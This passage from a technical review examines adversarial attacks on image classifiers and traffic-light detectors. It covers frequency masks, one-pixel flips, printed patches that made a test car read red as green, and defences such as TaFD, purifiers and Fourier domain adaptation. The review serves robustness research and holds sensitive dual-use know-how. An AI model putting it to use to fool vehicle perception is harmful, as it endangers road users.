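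Despite the method's name, its improvement came more from using separate weights for separate attacks than from frequency. When Xie and colleagues removed the recognition of attack types, average accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 31.9% to 26.0%. When they removed only the frequency transform and masks, it fell to 29.4%. The masks helped most against the Euclidean attack, raising accuracy from 23.6% to 33.8%, but slightly reduced accuracy against the ℓ∞ attack.

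A defence that first identifies the attack has an obvious weak point, because the attacker can try to be misidentified. Xie and colleagues tested this with an attacker who has full access to the model and tries both to cause a wrong label and to send the image to the wrong set of weights. When computing gradients, they replaced the all-or-nothing choice of weights with a smooth approximation so that the choice couldn't block the attack. As the attacker put more emphasis on misdirecting the image, TaFD's recognition of the ℓ∞ attack and ReColorAdv fell almost to zero, but accuracy did not fall below its level under the ordinary attack for any of the seven.

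They give two explanations for this. First, a pixel attack has to change its spectrum to be mistaken for a colour attack, and the weights that then receive it are trained for perturbations of that kind. Second, the attacker's two goals pull the gradient in different directions, which slows progress on the one that matters. Because of this second explanation, the test shows only that this combination of goals is a poor strategy. An attacker could try others, such as searching for the weakest set of weights and targeting only that set.

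None of the attacks in the TaFD paper repeats the 2019 experiment. The colour attacks are smooth but have no tight pixel limit, and the ℓ∞ attack has no frequency mask. All the images are also 32 pixels wide, the size at which Sharma and colleagues found no gain from a mask. The paper provides good evidence that a model can resist several known kinds of attack better than simple joint training allows, but it does not show how well the model would resist a smooth ℓ∞ perturbation on a large photograph.

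Diffusion purifiers take the opposite approach and try to remove any perturbation without identifying it. In *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) attacked three ImageNet classifiers by changing either the images' pixels or the magnitude or phase of their frequency components, then purified the images. The last column gives the range over the three attacks.

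| Classifier | No attack | Pixels | Magnitude | Phase | After purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 1.2% | 13.0% | 12.7% | 64.3–67.1% |
| ViT-B | 80.5% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 74.5–75.0% |
| Swin-B | 84.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 77.3–77.4% |

The purifier handled quite different spectra, since the distortions were mainly high-frequency for ResNet-50 and middle-to-low-frequency for the two transformers. But Amerehi and Healy computed each attack on the classifier and purified the result afterwards, which gave the purifier the same advantage that the 2017 preprocessors had against unrestricted attacks. Huang and colleagues note that attacks adapted to purifiers have exploited the purifiers' reliance on randomness, and that RobustBench excludes defences of this type because they need more careful testing.

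### What later work has retested

The finding that frequency matters, not just the size of the search space, has held up best. In 2020, *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* compared low-frequency and random projections in query attacks on clean models and also found that frequency mattered. More recent work supports the finding that a low-frequency mask gives no advantage on clean models. Wani and colleagues found that low-frequency PGD was no better than the unrestricted attack on a 2026 vision-language model.

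Every ImageNet classifier in the 2019 experiment was convolutional, so the results may not carry over to transformers. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) filtered PGD perturbations into low and high bands and found that transformers resist the high-frequency ones better than convolutional networks do. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) found transformers especially vulnerable to changes in the phase of low-frequency waves. A low-frequency mask may therefore weaken an attack less on a clean transformer than it did on NASNet.

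*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* reports similar evidence. It blurs attacked CIFAR-10 images heavily and then restores the finer frequencies step by step. Convolutional networks were almost as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones when only low frequencies were present. As the fine detail returned, their accuracy on attacked images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. Transformers showed an accuracy gap of 10 to 20 points between clean and attacked images from the start. Adversarially trained convolutional networks also showed a gap at low and middle frequencies. However, the experiment filters images after an unrestricted attack, so it shows which frequencies carry the attack's effect but not how strong an attack confined to one band could be.

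The evidence is most mixed on the claim that adversarial training gives little protection at low frequencies. The CIFAR-10 results from 2025 are consistent with a shift towards low frequencies, and Huang and colleagues describe the same shift in what robust models rely on. But Maiya and colleagues found that adversarial training improved robustness across the whole spectrum on two datasets of larger images. None of these studies tests the four equal-sized masks on a current adversarially trained ImageNet model at 4/255. Huang and colleagues train two such models but test them mainly with AutoAttack, which doesn't restrict frequency, so a high score could still hide the weakness that Sharma and colleagues found in 2019.

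## What is known about traffic-light detectors

No published experiment appears to have tested SPGD, or PGD with a low-frequency mask, on a traffic-light detector. Zhou and colleagues used NumbOD, the attack that favours fine detail, against general object detectors. The evidence on traffic lights is only indirect evidence about frequency. It comes from attacks that don't target specific frequencies, a defence tested on signs and lights together, and work on bad weather.

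### Boxes, scores and three kinds of failure

A traffic-light detector searches a camera frame and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "red" or "green" and a confidence score, whereas a classifier gives one answer for the whole image. The software drops boxes that score below a threshold. Researchers usually count a detection as correct if its label is right and its box overlaps the true one enough. They measure overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

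IoU is a stricter measure for small objects. If a box 10 pixels wide is four pixels too far to the right, its IoU is 6/14, or 0.43, which is below the common threshold of 0.5. The same error on a box 100 pixels wide gives 0.92. An attack on a distant light can therefore be counted as a success even if it only shifts the box by a few pixels.

*Fool the Stoplight* (Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three aims of attacks on traffic-light detectors. Suppose a detector reports a light when its score is above 0.5, and a red light scores 0.62 for red. A vanishing attack pushes that score below 0.5, so the detector misses the light. A fabrication attack raises the score of an empty patch of the frame above 0.5, so the detector reports a light that isn't there. A mislabelling attack keeps the box but makes "green" score higher than "red".

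Many automated vehicles carry a map of traffic-light positions, so they can notice when a light is missing or appears in an odd place. A light in the right place with the wrong colour is harder to catch, which is why Pavlitska and colleagues concentrate on mislabelling. A success rate that pools missing, invented and mislabelled lights is a poor measure of how often red becomes green.

### Low for the frame or low for the light?

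A frequency mask applies to the whole frame, but a traffic light may fill only a tiny part of it. With cutoff n in a frame d pixels wide, the shortest allowed wave is about 2d/n pixels long. The table uses a frame 1,280 pixels wide and a light 10 pixels wide. The last two rows keep the same share of frequencies as the cutoffs of 32 and 128 that Sharma and colleagues used on images 299 pixels wide.

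| Cutoff | Share n/d | Shortest wave | Waves across the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 32 | 0.025 | 80 pixels | 0.13 |
| n = 137 | 0.107 | 18.7 pixels | 0.5 |
| n = 548 | 0.43 | 4.7 pixels | 2.1 |

At n = 32, a traffic light spans an eighth of a wave. With a budget of eight grey levels, a light at the crest of the wave gets a nearly uniform tint, which varies by less than one level from the middle to the edge. On the steepest part of the wave, the tint goes from about −3 levels on one side of the light to +3 on the other. By Bernstein's inequality, adding slower waves can't make this slope steeper within the same budget.

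A smooth perturbation can tint a lamp by shifting each colour channel by a different amount. A lamp with red, green and blue values of 220, 40 and 40 could become 212, 48 and 40, which is still plainly red to a person. Whether this would change a detector's output is an open question. The detector also uses the housing, the pole and the background, which the perturbation alters too.

At n/d = 0.43, about two full waves fit within the same light, enough to produce visible stripes or blotches inside the lamp. Both perturbations meet some definition of "low-frequency", but this one adds texture to the light while the other changes its colour, so a result for one would be weak evidence about the other.

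Real traffic lights vary a good deal in size. Pavlitska and colleagues list the average bounding-box size in each of four traffic-light datasets, and the table compares these sizes with wavelengths of 80 and 4.7 pixels.

| Dataset | Average box, pixels | 80-pixel waves across its width | 4.7-pixel waves across its width |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSTLD | 11 × 23 | 0.14 | 2.4 |
| DTLD | 16 × 51 | 0.20 | 3.4 |
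| HDTLR | 20 × 55 | 0.25 | 4.3 |
| LISA | 35 × 56 | 0.44 | 7.5 |

Height also matters, because most traffic lights stack their lamps vertically. LISA frames are 1,280 × 960 pixels, so a cutoff of 32 allows vertical waves as short as 60 pixels. In an average LISA box, the centres of the top and bottom lamps are roughly 37 pixels apart. A vertical wave 74 pixels long could therefore darken the red lamp and brighten the green one, even under the strictest mask in the first table. The same wave would be much less effective on a light half that size.

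A light also appears larger in the image as the car approaches. The largest bounding box in DTLD is 185 pixels wide, so more than two 80-pixel waves fit across it. A perturbation that only tints a distant light can therefore create a pattern across a nearby one.

Cropping changes the scale again. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, uses a map to find the regions where lights should appear and runs its detector on them. If an attacker applied the mask to a crop 160 pixels wide, n = 32 would allow waves as short as 10 pixels, instead of 80. A useful experiment would therefore report the shortest wavelength in pixels and the size of the lights, as well as n.

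### Small changes to the whole image

Pavlitska and colleagues found only two earlier studies of small digital perturbations on traffic-light networks. In one, from 2020, Wan and colleagues attacked classifiers that label lights as red, yellow or green, trained on 477 synthetic images from a driving simulator. They used the boundary attack, the Carlini-Wagner attack, a one-pixel attack, and small rotations and shifts. Guo and colleagues had already built low-frequency versions of the first two attacks, so comparing these with the originals on the same classifiers would have been fairly easy.

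The second study, *SITAR* (Yang and Yang, 2024), ran PGD on Apollo's whole traffic-light pipeline, using 400 selected images and allowing changes to any pixel in the frame. An attack counted as successful if the light disappeared, its box missed the true position or its colour was wrong. This is the closest published test to the missing one, since it used PGD on a real detection pipeline. But Pavlitska and colleagues mention no frequency limit in their account of it, and its definition of success doesn't separate hiding a light from changing its detected colour.

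From their descriptions, these detectors seem to be ordinary models without adversarial training. If so, we would expect no gain from a low-frequency mask, based on the ImageNet results. This expectation extrapolates from classifiers to detectors, and from objects that fill the picture to objects a few pixels wide.

*FGSM attacks on traffic light recognition of the apollo autonomous driving system* also tested Apollo's model, using FGSM, a weaker attack, in normal, bright, rainy and foggy conditions. It reports that the model resisted the attack well in normal conditions. Because FGSM is weak, this result gives only an upper limit on the model's robustness.

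*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) describes a digital attack on the network that won a traffic-light challenge run by Nexar, a dashcam company. The network is a classifier that labels a whole dashcam image as red, green or no light, without drawing boxes. The attack needs no gradients. It finds visually distinctive spots in the image, then searches through possible pixel changes much as a chess program searches through moves.

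In one example, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence. In two others, changing one pixel made it classify a green light as red, with 56% and 76% confidence. Over 1,000 images, the attack had to change an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 colour values, which is less than two pixels' worth. When the target label was always green, the attack succeeded on all 500 images that the network had not already labelled green, changing 3.23 values on average. Some of those 500 images may have contained no traffic light.

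Changing a single pixel affects all the frequency bands. For example, raising the second pixel in the earlier four-pixel row by 8 changes the four DCT coefficients by 4.0, 2.2, −4.0 and −5.2. In a full image, the energy similarly spreads over the whole table of coefficients. These flips therefore show that the network was fragile, but not which frequencies it was fragile to.

Wicker and colleagues also changed individual values by an unusually large amount. They moved each altered value to its maximum or minimum, a change of up to 255 levels, or about 32 times the standard ℓ∞ budget of eight levels. In Euclidean length, however, one fully changed pixel is less than a third as large as a perturbation that moves every value in the image by eight levels.

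Wicker and colleagues did not try masking the finished perturbation, which would be a simple way to learn more. On an image 112 pixels wide, a mask with n = 32 keeps about 8% of a one-pixel change on average, and turns a spike of 255 levels into a smooth bump roughly 21 levels high. If the masked perturbation still changed the network's answer, its low frequencies alone would be enough for the attack to work.

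To test whether a fine change could survive being photographed, researchers altered a few pixels in a photograph of traffic lights in Oxford, printed the result and photographed the print at several angles and distances. YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, still labelled the lights as ovens, microwaves or television screens. This is evidence against the idea that only smooth perturbations survive being photographed, but it comes from only a handful of pictures.

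### Printed patches and the smoothness penalty

Pavlitska and colleagues attack traffic-light detectors with posters rather than small changes to an image's pixels. The attacker has full access to the detector and computes one pattern that should work on any image, then places it under each traffic light. Anyone can see the pattern, so its changes to the pixels don't have to be small. The attacker aims to change the light's predicted label without moving its bounding box.

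They tested YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 models on the four datasets above and obtained red-to-green flips on all of them. They give no success rates, so their comparisons are qualitative. BSTLD was the easiest dataset to attack, perhaps because it has only four classes. On LISA and HDTLR, the patches also made the detector miss some lights and report nonexistent ones on the poster. YOLOv7 was slightly more vulnerable than YOLOv8, and larger lights were easier to attack than smaller ones in the same image.

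A smoothness penalty called total variation discourages high-frequency patterns by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels. On the datasets, the ordinary classification loss plus this penalty was enough to produce smooth-looking patches with stable label changes, so a patch doesn't need pixel-level noise to change a light's label.

But a total variation penalty is not a low-frequency mask. Compare three rows of pixels, using the sum of absolute differences:

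| Row | Total variation | Squared length in the finest wave, after removing the average |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp: 0, 3, 6, 9 | 9 | 0.5% |
| Edge: 0, 0, 9, 9 | 9 | 15% |
| Alternating: 0, 9, 0, 9 | 27 | 85% |

The penalty is large for the alternating row but the same for the ramp and the edge. A patch made with the penalty can therefore still contain high frequencies, because it can consist of flat areas of colour with sharp borders. The outline of the poster adds another sharp border. Pavlitska and colleagues also show a patch for their road test that was made without the penalty, but they don't compare the attack's success with and without it.

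A poster under an average BSTLD light covers only a few tens of pixels, so shrinking the pattern to fit removes its finest detail before it reaches the detector. Smooth patches might do well simply because shrinking leaves little except coarse detail.

The patches may also work by imitating traffic lights. Those computed for the road test looked more like traffic lights than the others did. In a lab test, a map of the image areas that most influenced the detector showed a strong green response at the top of one patch. Pavlitska and colleagues added a second penalty on green areas to keep the detector from finding a new green light on the poster. A coarse green blob is a low-frequency pattern, but a detector that reports it as a green light may not be generally vulnerable to smooth perturbations.

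Results were weaker in physical tests than in digital ones. With a mobile traffic light of the kind used at roadworks, one patch flipped the label in digital tests, but the printed version only suppressed the red detection.

The final test used an automated car on a closed site in Karlsruhe. Its system combines detections over time and checks them against a map. The system filtered out nonexistent lights and reported hidden ones as "unknown". At junctions with several lights, attacking one had no effect on the decision because the system relied on the others. The patch barely lowered the system's confidence under a clear sky, but under cloud it sometimes made the system read red as green, and the car drove on without slowing. The system recovered the true colour close to the light, but so late that the car stopped beyond the line.

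This is good evidence that a visible pattern can mislead a complete driving system under some conditions. It also shows that results for a single detector, including those from any future frequency experiment, poorly predict what a car will do.

Some other physical attacks probably produce smoother changes. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes a translucent sticker on the camera that hides every object of one class without affecting other detections. It fooled a driver-assistance system in tests with traffic lights and with stop signs. The sticker is far out of focus because it is on the lens, so it should appear as a soft tint, which is closer to a low-frequency perturbation than a printed poster is. The survey does not report the perturbation's frequency spectrum, and nothing limits the tint to small changes in pixel values.

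### A defence tested on signs and lights together

Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2025), in *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles*, report that their defence cut attack success from 37.4% to 18.2%. A journal version, Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2026), repeats both figures. The figures cover much more than adversarial attacks on traffic lights.

First, they pool traffic signs with traffic lights. With the defence in place, the rate was 14.1% for lights and 22.3% for signs. Second, many of the "attacks" are natural disturbances such as rain, glare, dirt and blur. Third, the journal version counts a detection as a successful attack if the label is wrong or the box has an IoU below 0.5, so a light that the detector would have missed anyway also counts.

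The journal version breaks down the 548 remaining failures. Only 76 were red lights read as green, about 2.5% of all the signs and lights in the test.

The defence has several layers, which the preprint adds one at a time:

| Defence so far | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (YOLOv8m) | 37.4% |
| + feature squeezing | 34.2% |
| + softened confidence scores | 30.8% |
| + choosing the camera with the more certain output | 27.3% |
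| + cross-checking the two cameras | 23.6% |
| + voting across video frames | 18.2% |

Only feature squeezing acts directly on the spatial detail of the image. It rounds each pixel value to one of 32 levels and applies a 3 × 3 median filter. It accounts for about three of the 19 points gained, though its share might have been larger or smaller with the layers in a different order.

A median filter of this size would erase a lone changed pixel like those of Wicker and colleagues, but it would leave a uniform tint unchanged. The rounding can preserve a tint too. It works in steps of eight grey levels, so if a perturbation brightens the whole light by exactly eight levels, every pixel moves up one step unless its value hits the maximum. With n = 32, the perturbation on a small light would be almost the same as this. Voting across frames wouldn't necessarily help either, since a tint that persists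 through the window of five to seven frames can determine the result.

Joshi and colleagues ran gradient attacks that accounted for the defence. In the journal version, the attacker used PGD and averaged gradients through the defensive layers, and the defence lowered the attack's success rate from 42.1% to 26.4%. These two figures are the more relevant pair for adversarial robustness. The researchers describe no frequency-limited attack, so it is unknown whether a frequency mask would have raised the 26.4% success rate.

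The preprint also reports average precision for each colour of light:

| Light | Undisturbed | Disturbed | Disturbed, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 91.2% | 73.6% | 85.4% |
| Green | 90.8% | 71.2% | 84.7% |
| Yellow | 88.4% | 68.9% | 82.3% |

All of these figures warrant caution because the preprint and the journal version describe the experiment differently. The preprint uses clips of at least 15 seconds, while the journal version uses one-second clips. One layer is "defensive distillation", a training method, in the preprint, but a rescaling of the outputs with no extra training in the journal version. The preprint counts only wrong labels as successful attacks, while the journal version also counts failed detections. The headline results are still identical to the decimal point, which is hard to explain if the procedure actually changed.

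### Rain, fog and borrowed low frequencies

Work on bad weather deals with frequency more directly, though without an attacker. Gakhar, Guha and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Domain Adaptation for Traffic Light Detection in Adverse Weather*, wanted detectors trained on clear scenes to work in rain and fog. They took each clear training image, replaced the strength of its low-frequency waves with those from a rainy or foggy image, and left the position of the waves (their phase) alone:

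$$|\hat z_k| = \begin{cases} |\hat w_k| & \text{if } k \in B_\beta \\ |\hat c_k| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \arg \hat z_k = \arg \hat c_k$$

Here c is the clear image, w is the bad-weather image and z is the new training image. A hat marks the Fourier coefficient at frequency k, bars denote its magnitude and arg denotes its phase. B_β is a central block of low frequencies that widens as β grows. The new image still shows the clear scene, with its lights in the same places, but has some of the look of the bad-weather image.

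The shortest wave in the block is about 1/β pixels long, or 6.7 pixels at the recommended setting of β = 0.15. One and a half of these waves fit across a light 10 pixels wide, so much of this "low"-frequency swap is texture at the scale of the light.

They tested four YOLO models on images with artificial rain and fog. The table gives mean average precision at an IoU of 0.5, and β = 0 means training on clear images only.

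| Model | β = 0 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 | β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m | 76.6% | 72.4% | 82.6% | 92.8% |
| YOLOv6m | 80.9% | 95.4% | 84.3% | 91.4% |
| YOLOv8m | 87.3% | 76.7% | 92.7% | 95.6% |
| YOLOv10n | 77.4% | 96.4% | 90.3% | 92.7% |

Every model improved at β = 0.15, but the results only partly support Gakhar and colleagues' conclusion that performance rises with β. YOLOv6m and YOLOv10n did best at β = 0.05, where the other two models did worse than with no adaptation. Such large differences between similar models suggest that something besides the width of the band affected the results.

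The experiment shows that changing the low frequencies in training images can make traffic-light detectors much better in simulated bad weather. It doesn't measure the smallest smooth change that would make a detector fail, which an adversarial test would measure, and it has no comparison in which the high frequencies are swapped instead. The results also pool fog, which is a smooth veil, with rain, which Gakhar and colleagues drew as streaks three pixels thick, so we can't tell which kind of change made the detectors perform worse.

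*TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a testing method that could separate these effects. The tool changes the weather, the camera conditions or the traffic lights in real images, then checks whether the detector's answers follow rules for how each change should affect them. If the tool adds fog, for example, a red light should still be detected as red. The same rule would apply to a perturbation limited to one frequency band, so a tester could add smooth and fine perturbations of equal size and count the errors separately for small and large lights.
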